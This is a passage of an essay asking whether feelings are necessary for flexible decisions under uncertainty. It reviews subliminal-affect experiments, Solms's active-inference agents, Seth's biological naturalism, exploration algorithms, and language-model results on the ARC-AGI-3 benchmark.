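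In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) repeated the main result in the same laboratory with 50 students, after replacing five others who had noticed the hidden images. The students drank about 37 grams after happy faces and 29 grams after angry ones, with no significant difference in mood. In a second experiment, students also drank more after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, such as a gun, again with no significant change in mood. Words with similar emotional meanings tended to have the opposite effect on drinking, which nobody had predicted.

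In the first of these experiments, about half the students saw each face for a fifth of a second, long enough to recognise a smile, and even they reported no change in mood. Perhaps a few quick smiles don't change how people feel, or perhaps a scale from unpleasant to pleasant misses the change. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (2012) found that hidden words altered the potency of people's moods (roughly, how strong or weak they felt) but not how pleasant those moods were. Researchers could check the scale with something that reliably improves mood a little, such as a small gift. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about mood "very tentative" and say that it needs much larger samples.

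### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, who helped run the 2005 studies, distinguishes "wanting", the dopamine-driven pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure reaction when it arrives. He uses quotation marks because he means brain processes that need not be conscious. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips at a sweet taste, but they won't go and eat. People with an addiction may crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

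In the second drink study, the hidden faces changed how much of the drink thirsty students wanted, but not how delicious they rated it. They wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, and only a sip or two after angry ones. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) explains that thirst makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to a drink, and the unconscious reaction to a face then strengthens or weakens this response. The article accepts that glimpsing an angry face is not the same as having the full emotion. In *What is an unconscious emotion* (2003), Berridge and Winkielman had argued for unconscious "liking" as well. That may exist, but the taste ratings are not evidence for it.

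Solms has a good reply, because the students could say that they wanted more of the drink, so they were aware of a desire even if their general mood was the same. Their reaction to the face may have been unconscious but still influenced their choice through a feeling about the drink. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask thirsty people how much they wanted the drink just before pouring it, and find that the faces changed the amount poured but not the desire.

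Drinking more because of a hidden smile also shows little flexibility. The face contained no information about the drink, so a student who ignored it would have chosen just as well. The experiments are reasonable evidence that an unconscious reaction can bias a choice. Testing whether such a reaction can help someone solve an unfamiliar problem would require a task in which the hidden signal carried useful information.

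### Learning from hidden symbols

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) used a task of this kind in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. On each trial, an unfamiliar symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled patterns that made it invisible. The player then either played safe, which earned nothing, or took a risk, which won £1 with one symbol, lost £1 with another and neither won nor lost money with a third.

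The 20 players won an average of £7.50, whereas guessing would have earned them nothing on average. By the end they were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers later let them see the symbols, the players said they had never seen them, yet they liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain, followed the expected rewards and prediction errors of a standard learning model. But the learning was weak. Pessiglione and colleagues say that players who could see the symbols would have mastered the game in one or two trials.

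Later results conflict. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from hidden symbols, but only when people were attending to the place where the symbol appeared. Skora and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this kind of learning needs awareness. Some of the disagreement might arise because players who occasionally glimpse part of a symbol can learn from it. Pessiglione and colleagues excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts.

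Neither outcome would settle Solms's claim, because only the symbols were hidden. Players could see whether they had won or lost, and could feel pleased or disappointed. Learning under these conditions involves unconscious perception, which Solms accepts, but not necessarily unconscious affect. The researchers also told players to follow their intuition and take the risk if they felt they would win. Some players may have had a faint good feeling about a symbol without knowing why, which is roughly how Solms thinks feelings help. If Skora and colleagues are right that people must be aware of the symbol, it doesn't follow that they must feel anything about it.

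### Zombies, currencies and by-products

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. An affective zombie would feel nothing but still flinch from fire, look for company when alone and do everything else that feelings lead people to do. According to Solms and colleagues, Thomas Nagel accepted in a 2021 comment on Solms's book that an affective zombie is logically impossible.

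If Nagel is right, an exact working copy of a frightened animal would be frightened too. The claim that feelings are necessary goes further, because it also covers systems that solve the same problems in a different way. Solms and colleagues imagine one such system, a zombie, when they discuss animals that return to a place where they received a pleasurable drug. The zombie also returns, but only because a faulty sensor registers the drug as food. They conclude that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent feels anything.

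Daniel Dennett doubted that anything is left to explain about a conscious state once all its effects are known, and he thought that explaining those effects would dissolve the hard problem. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he asks what happens next when something becomes conscious. For example, someone who notices that they are thirsty may remember a tap, stop reading, get up and mention it to a friend. Dennett wrote a friendly commentary on Solms in 2021. The Psybertron blog post *Information Processing Illusion?* quotes him as wanting to show "how the brain harnesses affect to get the many jobs done". A reader commented under the post that Dennett did not share Solms's certainty that affect is always conscious.

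Dennett's approach suggests a different reading of the drink studies. A good mood usually leads people to drink more and to report feeling good, but the thirsty students did only the first. There may be no further fact about whether they "really" felt something.

Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry, whom Solms and colleagues cite as allies, gave experience a larger role in a 2022 paper. They argued that people do things because their experiences matter to them, and that experience may work as a kind of mental currency for comparing very different things. Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, also describes pleasure and displeasure as a common currency. He argues that this currency evolved when animals became complex enough to need a way to coordinate many needs and possible actions.

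Solms gives the differences between feelings almost the opposite function. He thinks thirst and fear feel different because the brain cannot reduce them to a common denominator. The two ideas are compatible, since a brain could keep its needs separate and then compare them. But neither function seems to require experience. Between them, the agents simulated by Keramati and Gutkin and by Dulberg and colleagues performed both, and neither simulation assumed that its agents felt anything.

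Veit holds that feeling bad is the same thing as being in a certain regulatory state, experienced from the inside. On this view, feeling doesn't give the animal an extra push. It has effects in the same way that the heat of a gas does, although that heat is only the motion of its molecules. This is a good answer to the worry that feelings do nothing, but it leaves open which regulatory states are feelings. Veit accepts that even bacteria evaluate their surroundings, and that sea slugs may feel nothing although they evaluate in fairly rich ways. He would look for animals that trade one need off against another, but the simulated agents did that too.

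Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain activity causes both feelings and behaviour, and that feelings have no effects of their own. William James objected in 1890 that this would make it a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant. If feelings had no effects, burns could have felt pleasant and people would still have pulled their hands away.

James's objection is strong, but it supports Veit's view as much as the idea that feelings are a separate cause. If the pain of a burn is the same thing as the state that makes someone pull away, there is no coincidence to explain.

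Veit's own evolutionary argument is weaker. Daichi Suzuki, one of his critics, suspects that consciousness is a by-product of the way brains make predictions. Veit replies that natural selection would have removed consciousness if it had no benefit. But selection removes a useless trait only if the trait reduces an animal's chances of surviving or reproducing. The whiteness of bones, for example, has lasted without benefiting the animal because it comes from the minerals that make bones hard.

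### How to separate a felt signal from an unfelt one

A direct test of the feeling claim needs a bodily signal that people feel only some of the time, and a problem they can solve only by using it. Researchers could build a safe version of the room full of carbon dioxide. Volunteers would breathe through a mask while choosing routes through an unfamiliar virtual building, and each choice would raise or lower the carbon dioxide in the mask. The changes would be small enough that volunteers felt only some of them, even though their breathing responded to all of them. After each choice, volunteers would say whether breathing had become easier, harder or neither. Occasionally, the good routes would become bad without warning.

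If volunteers learned the routes and adapted to the reversals as well from changes they did not feel as from changes they did, that would be strong evidence against the claim that feeling is needed. If they learned only from changes they felt, Solms would have much better evidence than he has now. However, people may notice a change because their brain responds to it more strongly, and that stronger response, rather than the feeling, could be what helps them learn.

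To deal with this, the researchers would have to change how breathing feels without changing the response to carbon dioxide. They might tell some volunteers that a dummy pill makes breathing more comfortable, and check that this changed only how breathing felt. They could then compare a large change that people barely felt with a small one that they felt clearly. If choices followed how breathing felt rather than how strongly the brain and lungs responded, that would favour Solms.

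Another group could take the pill and watch a dial showing the carbon dioxide level. These volunteers would be conscious of the information without feeling the discomfort. If they did as well as people who felt short of breath, flexible choice would seem to need conscious information but not an unpleasant feeling. Solms could object that people who watch a dial still care about doing well, and feel pleased or annoyed as the needle moves. The researchers would therefore also have to ask about those feelings and check whether volunteers with the weakest ones were slower to change their route.

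## Artificial agents that explore, with and without needs of their own

A computer program could take a volunteer's place in the carbon dioxide experiment. It would receive each reading as a number, choose routes through the virtual building, and have to detect when a good route turned bad. Programs that make choices with little information have existed for decades. The standard ones have no needs or body, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. Every unfamiliar problem they solve is evidence against the claim that feelings are necessary, at least for that kind of problem.

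An agent that learns from reward can't always repeat the action that has brought the most reward so far, because it might never discover a better one. It has to explore, which means giving up some immediate reward to gain information.

### Two rules for trying the unfamiliar

Suppose a program can choose between two options, each giving a reward between 0 and 1. It has tried option A 50 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.5. A looks slightly better, but two tries are very weak evidence about B.

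The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus for lack of evidence. In a standard version, the score of each option is

$$\text{score} = \text{average payoff} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of tries so far across all the options and $n$ is the number of tries of this one.

| | Tries | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
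| Option B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 2.49 |

The program picks the higher score, so it tries B. The 2.49 only ranks B as more worth investigating. It isn't a forecast, since no try can yield more than 1 point. If B went on averaging 0.5, the program would try it another 31 times before returning to A, and would lose about 3 points in total by doing so. But if B really averaged 0.9, the extra tries would reveal this, while a program that always took the higher average might never have tried B again.

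Thompson sampling, introduced in a 1933 paper, uses chance instead of a bonus. Suppose each try wins either 1 or nothing, and A has won 30 times out of 50 and B once out of 2. Suppose also that the program started out treating all winning rates as equally likely. Before each choice, it draws one plausible winning rate for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. Most draws for A fall between 0.46 and 0.73, because 50 tries have narrowed down its rate, while those for B range from about 0.1 to 0.9. B gets the higher draw about 36 per cent of the time. As evidence about B accumulates, its draws vary less and the program settles on whichever option is better.

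Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, class Thompson sampling as a refined form of random exploration and the upper confidence bound as goal-directed, because it favours the options with the most uncertainty. As written here, both rules assume that the odds stay the same. If A suddenly got worse, 50 old results would hide the change for a while. Counting only recent tries would reduce this problem, with much the same effect as a high learning rate.

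The bonus makes a program favour options it knows little about, whereas most people who considered Ellsberg's urns avoided the one with the unknown mixture. Part of the difference is that those people were considering a single bet. Someone who could bet on the same urn a hundred times, putting the ball back after each draw, would do well to try the unknown mixture, because it might turn out to be 80 per cent red. Trying an uncertain option is more valuable when the player can use the information later. A program can take account of that without finding uncertainty pleasant or unpleasant.

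### Where the reward and the options come from

A defender of the necessity claim can object that somebody had to specify the program's options, A and B, and what counts as a payoff, while an animal in an unfamiliar place has nobody to do this for it.

A good reply to the complaint that an artificial agent's payoff came from a programmer is that evolution supplied ours. No one decides to find suffocation unpleasant, and if a goal had to come from nowhere to count, human goals wouldn't count either. Solms and colleagues defend their own artificial agent against this complaint by tracing the goodness and badness of feelings to the fact that it is good for an organism to survive and reproduce, and bad for it to die.

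The reply works less well for the list of options. Evolution did not give the visitor in the first section the idea of offering to walk the bereaved friend's dog. Neither of the rules above can produce a new option like that, though the example of the would-be baker suggested that feelings can't either. So the objection identifies a real limit of these programs, but it doesn't show that the limit comes from a lack of feeling. More elaborate exploring agents can have the same limit. For example, Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that their agent already knows how many states and kinds of observation there are, and leave open how it could learn this.

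### Wanted outcomes and informative outcomes

In the upper confidence bound rule, the programmer adds the bonus as a separate term. Active inference, the family of models that Solms uses, derives both exploration and the pursuit of rewards from one quantity, called expected free energy. The agent calculates it for each plan and picks the plan with the lowest value:

$$G = -\,(\text{expected information gain}) - (\text{expected log preference})$$

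The information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The log preference is how strongly it prefers the outcomes it expects, measured on the scale that Pattisapu and colleagues used for the lost wallet. So a plan scores well if its outcomes are likely to be informative, wanted or both.

For example, suppose a hungry agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the four seasons. It knows a square that has food only in spring. It can go there or climb a hill from which it will see what season it is. Its preference is 0.5 for finding food, 0.1 for finding nothing, and 0.1 for each of the four possible views from the hill.

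| | Climb the hill | Go to the spring food |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| Expected log preference | −2.30 | −1.90 |
| Expected free energy | 0.92 | 1.34 |
| Expected free energy if the agent knows it is spring | 2.30 | 0.69 |

If the agent followed only its preferences, it would gamble on the food. But the hill would reveal the season for certain, while the food square would reveal only whether it is spring, so the hill has the lower expected free energy. Once the agent knows it is spring, neither plan would give it new information, so it stops exploring and goes to the food.

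Schwartenbeck and colleagues distinguish two things an agent may want to find out. One is what the current situation is, as in "Is there milk in my tea?" The other is how the world works, as in "What does milky tea taste like?", and that answer will still be useful tomorrow. A fuller version of the formula has a separate term for this second kind of learning. An agent that is certain an option gives a reward half the time has nothing to learn from trying it again, but an agent that only suspects this can still learn from another try.

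Psychologists might call this behaviour curiosity. The calculation itself compares sets of probabilities, and nothing in it requires the agent to feel curious.

### Foraging through four seasons

Solms and his colleagues built a larger version of this problem in *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023). The numbers here come from the paper's August 2025 version. Simulated agents live on a 10-by-10 grid with food, water and a place to sleep, whose positions depend on the season. The season has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step, and the agent can see it only from a hill near the middle. The agent dies if it goes too long without food (the limit is 22 steps), water (20) or sleep (25). A trial ends when the agent dies or after 100 steps, and the agent carries what it has learned into the next trial.

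The agents knew the layout of the grid and how often the seasons change. They had to learn where each resource was in each season. Hodson and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which searched up to nine steps ahead:

- Sophisticated Inference, the parent algorithm, minimises expected free energy. It imagines what it would come to believe about the season after each action, but it doesn't imagine improving its map of the resources.
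- Sophisticated Learning, the new algorithm, also imagines how its map would change, including what later observations would reveal about earlier ones.
- A Bayes-adaptive learner imagines improving its map too, but it values information only if the information is likely to lead to more reward.
- The fourth agent was the same Bayes-adaptive learner with an upper confidence bound bonus.

An agent may find food without knowing the season. If it walks three steps to the hill and sees that it is winter, there is about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) that it was also winter when the agent found the food. The agent can then mark that square as a source of food in winter. The new algorithm can plan this detour in advance, and Hodson and colleagues saw that the agent often went to the hill right after finding a resource.

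| Average steps survived | First 20 trials | Trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive learner | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive learner with bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

The paper's main result is that in early trials the new agent survived 8.2 per cent longer than its parent algorithm and 35 per cent longer than the Bayes-adaptive learner, but those percentages match the estimates for trial 40. In the first 20 trials, its lead was about 11 per cent over the parent algorithm and 5 per cent over the Bayes-adaptive learner. In the first few trials, the Bayes-adaptive agents did slightly better than the others, which spent more time going to the hill.

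The percentages arguably understate the advantage. An agent that found nothing would last about 20 steps before dying of thirst. At trial 40, the new agent lasted 20.8 steps beyond that, about twice the Bayes-adaptive learner's 10.3.

The new agent and the parent algorithm reached about the same level in the end, but the new agent got there 40 per cent faster. When the researchers gave the agents a correct map at the start, the Bayes-adaptive learner did better than the parent algorithm, probably because the parent algorithm kept visiting the hill when it had little left to learn. The bonus treated the hill as no more informative than any other unvisited square, which made the Bayes-adaptive learner perform worse.

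The new agent also got stuck quite often. If a few unlucky observations convinced it that a certain square had somewhere to sleep in autumn, it would keep going there, find nothing and die before it could correct the mistake. The uncertainty term did not prevent this failure of flexibility, because the agent was confident in its false belief. Hodson and colleagues also say they chose the environment to test the expected strengths of their algorithm, so the algorithm might not have the same advantage elsewhere.

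They describe the task as one of radical uncertainty, which is true only in the sense that the agents didn't know some of the probabilities. The agents knew there were four seasons and three resources, and nothing outside that list could happen.

### Is feeling needed to explain the gain?

It is hard to see how feeling could explain why the new agent survived longer than the Bayes-adaptive learner. All four agents had the same three needs and the same penalty for dying, so if having needs and acting on them were enough for feeling, these two agents felt equally. The agents differed in how they valued information and what future learning they could simulate, and Hodson and colleagues explain the results only by those differences.

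Solms could reply that this was an early version, without the mechanism that he thinks produces feeling. Hodson and colleagues mention in a footnote that the foraging agent knew its needs with certainty. It had to infer the season, but at each step it knew exactly how long it had gone without water. According to Solms and colleagues, an agent with perfect access to its own state and the world would have no room for subjective experience.

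If that reply is right and the 2025 agent lacked what is needed for feeling, then it learned an unfamiliar map, balanced three needs and detected changes of season without feeling. This is some evidence against the claim that feeling is necessary, though not much, because a 10-by-10 grid with four seasons is far simpler than anything a rat has to deal with.

### An agent that has to infer its own needs

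Solms's team has since developed an agent that doesn't have direct access to its needs. They separate the agent from its simulated body and world with a Markov blanket, the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other.

A driver knows how much petrol is in the tank only through the gauge. If the gauge sticks at half full, the driver will plan for half a tank, whatever the tank contains. So once someone knows what the gauge shows, learning the true level doesn't help them to predict what the driver will believe. Mathematically, what is inside the blanket and what is outside are independent, given the blanket:

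$$p(\text{inside, outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket}) \times p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

The agent's blanket is an interface between pieces of software. One part of the program simulates the body and the world and tracks their true state. At each step it sends the agent a short list of observations, and the agent sends back an action. The body is outside the blanket along with the world, so the agent has to work out how hungry it is from limited evidence.

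The agent has three needs, which it keeps separate. It repeatedly estimates which need matters most, given what it might find nearby, then picks a plan and adjusts its confidence in that plan as results come in. In this theory, the agent's affect is its changing confidence that it will survive.

### Returning to a place that only seems to help

At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study consciousness in animals and machines voted informally on the most convincing test of whether such an agent feels something, and chose hedonic place preference. Zebrafish, for example, will spend more time in a part of the tank where they have received cocaine or morphine. Neither drug feeds them, and they could not have evolved to seek either one, so the natural explanation is that they like how the drugs feel.

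Solms and colleagues expect their agent to do something similar. Suppose a signal has always accompanied food, as a sweet taste might, and the experimenters now produce it in one location without any food. When the agent detects the signal, it infers that its hunger is falling and that this is a good place to reduce hunger. It therefore gives hunger priority when it is nearby, and comes back. Eventually its real need grows so large that the evidence from its body outweighs the misleading signal.

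Some invented numbers show why the quality of the evidence matters. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about whether it has been fed, and the sweet signal raises the odds that it has to 19 to 1. Its poor hunger gauge reads "hungry" 60 per cent of the time when the agent is hungry and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. Each "hungry" reading therefore cuts the odds that it has been fed by only a third, and it takes eight in a row before the agent concludes that it probably hasn't been. If the gauge were right 95 per cent of the time, two readings would be enough. With a poor gauge and a fresh sweet signal on each visit, the agent could go back many times.

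This is a prediction, as the paper does not report that the agent has taken the test. It also says that passing would not prove that the agent feels anything, since the paper's zombie with a faulty sensor would pass too. The paper instead bases its case on the mechanism, arguing that the agent has a point of view because it can be wrong about its own needs, and that it can be wrong because of the blanket.

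They also claim that an agent without felt uncertainty would detect the lack of food and stop going there. But in the calculation above, the gauge determines when the agent stops, so an unfeeling program with the same gauge would keep coming back for just as long. A bad gauge can therefore explain the place preference without the additional assumption of feeling.

"Subjective" also seems to have two meanings in this argument. The agent's estimate of its hunger is subjective in that it belongs to the agent and may be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that estimates its remaining charge from the voltage of an ageing battery has a subjective state in this sense. Solms and colleagues would say that the vacuum cleaner lacks competing needs and doesn't adjust its confidence in new situations. Engineers could add both features, and the machine would cope better with unfamiliar rooms. It's not obvious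 at which step it would start to feel something, or why.

Solms and colleagues say that conscious feeling results from our "necessarily paltry access" to our own bodies. If so, feeling helps animals manage with poor sensors, and a machine with better sensors might need less of it. Where engineers could install better sensors, that would count against the claim that feeling is necessary.

Conscium, a company with an interest in machine consciousness, and the Oppenheimer Memorial Trust helped fund the research behind the 2026 paper. Conscium also paid for travel and extra computing for the foraging study. Solms advises Conscium and the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM). These ties are a reason to agree on the tests before the results come in, as Solms also wants, though they don't make the work wrong.

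In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), Solms said he expected the agent to pass some of the main tests within three to five years, and that if it doesn't, the team has probably gone wrong somewhere. He considers the agent less intelligent than a zebrafish. The team is also making a virtual-reality version of the grid world in which people can report how they feel as they search. If people's unease changed with the confidence the model calculates, this would support Solms's account of what feelings track in humans, but it wouldn't show that the agent has feelings.

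### Networks with something at stake

The agent's needs are numbers in a simulation, and failing to meet them doesn't damage the program that makes the decisions. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to link needs more closely to the program itself. In *Need is All You Need*, they built a neural network whose ability to learn depended on the objects it was classifying.

The network had to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate, and those from 5 to 9 could raise it. After every 100 images, the network decided whether to "ingest" the digit in front of it. To decide, it simulated two versions of itself, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and checked which did better on the last 100 images. The researchers kept swapping the names of two digits at random, so a zero might suddenly count as a "nine".

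With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-adjusting network. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, was very erratic. In a test that alternated stable and volatile periods, the self-adjusting network raised its learning rate quickly when a volatile period began but lowered it slowly afterwards.

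Man and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability can help a learner adapt. I think the experiment shows only that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world is changing. People also adjusted their learning rates in this way in the racing-car experiment.

Man and colleagues did not compare their network with one that tests a higher and a lower learning rate directly and keeps the better one, with no digits to ingest and nothing at stake. Such a network might well perform just as well. In the published pseudocode, the digit decides only whether the network tests an increase or a decrease. Misreading a digit does no direct harm, because the network makes a change only if that change has just done better in the simulation. The study also used only two sets of simple images and did not compare the network with Adam, a standard method for adjusting the size of learning steps.

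In the simplest simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has no other source. The reward is a fall in the agent's need, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The agent hardly ever shared when its need depended only on its own energy, even if it could observe that its partner was starving. It began to share when the researchers added half of the partner's need to its own.

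In this simulation, low energy counts as a need of 3.00 and high energy as 0.05. If the agent is well fed and its partner isn't, passing the food reduces their combined need by 1.47, half of the partner's improvement. It also carries a 10 per cent risk that the agent's own energy will drop, which raises the agent's need by 0.29 on average. Without the added term, only that increase remains, however much the agent knows about its partner.

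This resembles the behaviour of the patients who knew which decks were bad but still chose from them. Information changes behaviour only if it affects what the decision-maker values. A term in an equation was enough to do this in the simulation, though in people it may happen through feeling.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make a broader case for vulnerable machines in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They reason that an agent whose sensors and limbs can break, and whose death is permanent, has to keep its future options open. To do this for long, it needs a good model of itself and its surroundings, including which actions it could never undo. Such a model should remain useful in new situations, unlike habits learned for one task. They define valence as a change in the agent's predicted ability to keep going. Persistently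 negative valence produces stress, which signals that the model needs revision.

This is close to Solms's view of what feelings are for, and it is plausible as engineering. The paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any new ones. It cites other researchers' agents, whose only goal is to keep as many future paths open as possible. Because a dead agent has no paths left, these agents go straight to food when their energy is low. Otherwise, they behave more variably. They don't need a separate reward for surviving or a built-in feeling of hunger.

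*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent that learns to use language while its body declines and can die. The authors tested one configuration in one scripted environment. The agent's health is a single quantity that only goes down, and the model of the body leaves out uncertain sensing. These are serious limitations under Solms's theory, in which feeling depends on an animal's uncertainty about its needs and on the difference between getting worse and getting better.

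### Does feeling depend on life?

Seth doubts that any of this would make a computer feel. In his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Seth argues, in part, that a simulation usually lacks the properties of what it simulates. A computer that simulates a storm doesn't get wet. A computer can really play chess, because playing chess consists of making the right moves, but consciousness may be more like the storm. Anyone who assumes that the right program would be conscious is assuming that consciousness is a kind of computation, which Seth thinks people accept too easily. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but brains may not have this division. Some of the electrical spikes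 that neurons use to communicate may also protect the cells from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so it is hard to separate signalling from cell maintenance.

Seth's positive argument starts from the same ideas as Solms's, that the brain predicts the state of the body in order to control it and that emotional experiences reflect how that control is going. Seth adds that each cell also has to keep itself going by continually rebuilding its own parts and its boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis. A computer, like a car factory, doesn't make itself. Seth suspects that experience grows out of this self-maintenance, so a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though perhaps not made of carbon.

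Solms and colleagues say that Seth concedes more than he intends. They quote his remark that robots could have real needs for energy and physical repair, and real forms of homeostasis, and say he accepts that this would give them real consciousness. Seth doesn't go that far in the remark, and he adds that such robots would lack autopoiesis, which is central to his argument. Solms and colleagues answer that autopoiesis can be engineered too, citing a 2013 paper by Friston. But that paper relied on a computer simulation, and Seth could say that simulated self-repair doesn't rebuild anything.

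Other critics attack the link between consciousness and life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of the free energy principle to rule out artificial consciousness. The objection has some force, since Solms starts from the same principle and concludes that a computer could feel. A forum post, *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, argues that Seth identifies features of the brain that could be essential to consciousness but lacks strong evidence that they are. That seems right, and Seth more or less agrees. He writes that his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether, although he later made it to general readers in a prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

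Seth treats intelligence differently from consciousness because intelligence is about what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of flexible behaviour would itself be flexible behaviour. He allows that some forms of intelligence might depend on living material in ways that computers can't reproduce.

Solms hopes eventually to put his agent into a robot with a real battery to keep charged and real parts to protect. Suppose the robot learned to forage in an unfamiliar building as flexibly as a rat. If Seth is right that feeling requires life, the robot would feel nothing, and its success would refute the claim that flexible decisions under uncertainty need feelings. If Solms is right that the agent's mechanism produces feeling, the robot would feel something and would not be a counterexample. The robot's success alone therefore could not settle whether feelings are necessary. A machine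 that foraged equally well without needs of its own, or with perfect knowledge of its needs, would be a counterexample under both theories.

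## Language models in unfamiliar tasks and their emotion representations

Large language models are good candidates for a machine that makes flexible decisions under uncertainty without feelings. Developers train these neural networks to predict text, mostly written by people, and then to act as assistants. In Solms's theory, an agent feels because it has several needs and must work out from poor evidence how well it is meeting them. A language model has no body to feed or battery to keep charged, so by those criteria it seems to feel nothing. Seth, who ties feeling to life, would agree. If language models can deal with unfamiliar situations as well as people can, they are evidence under either theory against the claim that flexible decisions require feelings.

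### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and the rest of the set. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

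In the experiments with racing cars and hidden snakes, people knew what they could win or lose and only had to learn the odds. A player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to discover what can happen and what to aim for, which is closer to radical uncertainty in the broad sense. The models are given a motive, though, because their instructions begin with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level:

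$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

The human figure is the median among the people who finished that level. Because of the squaring, a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more, as in this invented game:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
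|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The model earns 5.92 points out of 15, or 39 per cent, although it finished four of the five levels.

The Foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, though not everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six people finished all seven levels and one finished none. A model that scores 100 per cent therefore does better than many of the testers did.

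### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7 per cent.

ARC Prize then examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases where the models noticed what a key did but not what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves as a result. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then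 kept the theory in the second level, where it no longer worked.

The last mistake may be weaker evidence for Solms than it seems. A person whose clicks kept failing would probably get frustrated and try something else, but the next generation improved with better memory and no new way to register failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

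ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The first row is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the rest is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last figure is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but seems to list each model's best run.

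GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote itself short notes about where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test, where it could also run its own programs, it wrote one to plan a route through a maze with moving guards and another to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The second program calculated a prediction error, which Astra used to correct its model of the game.

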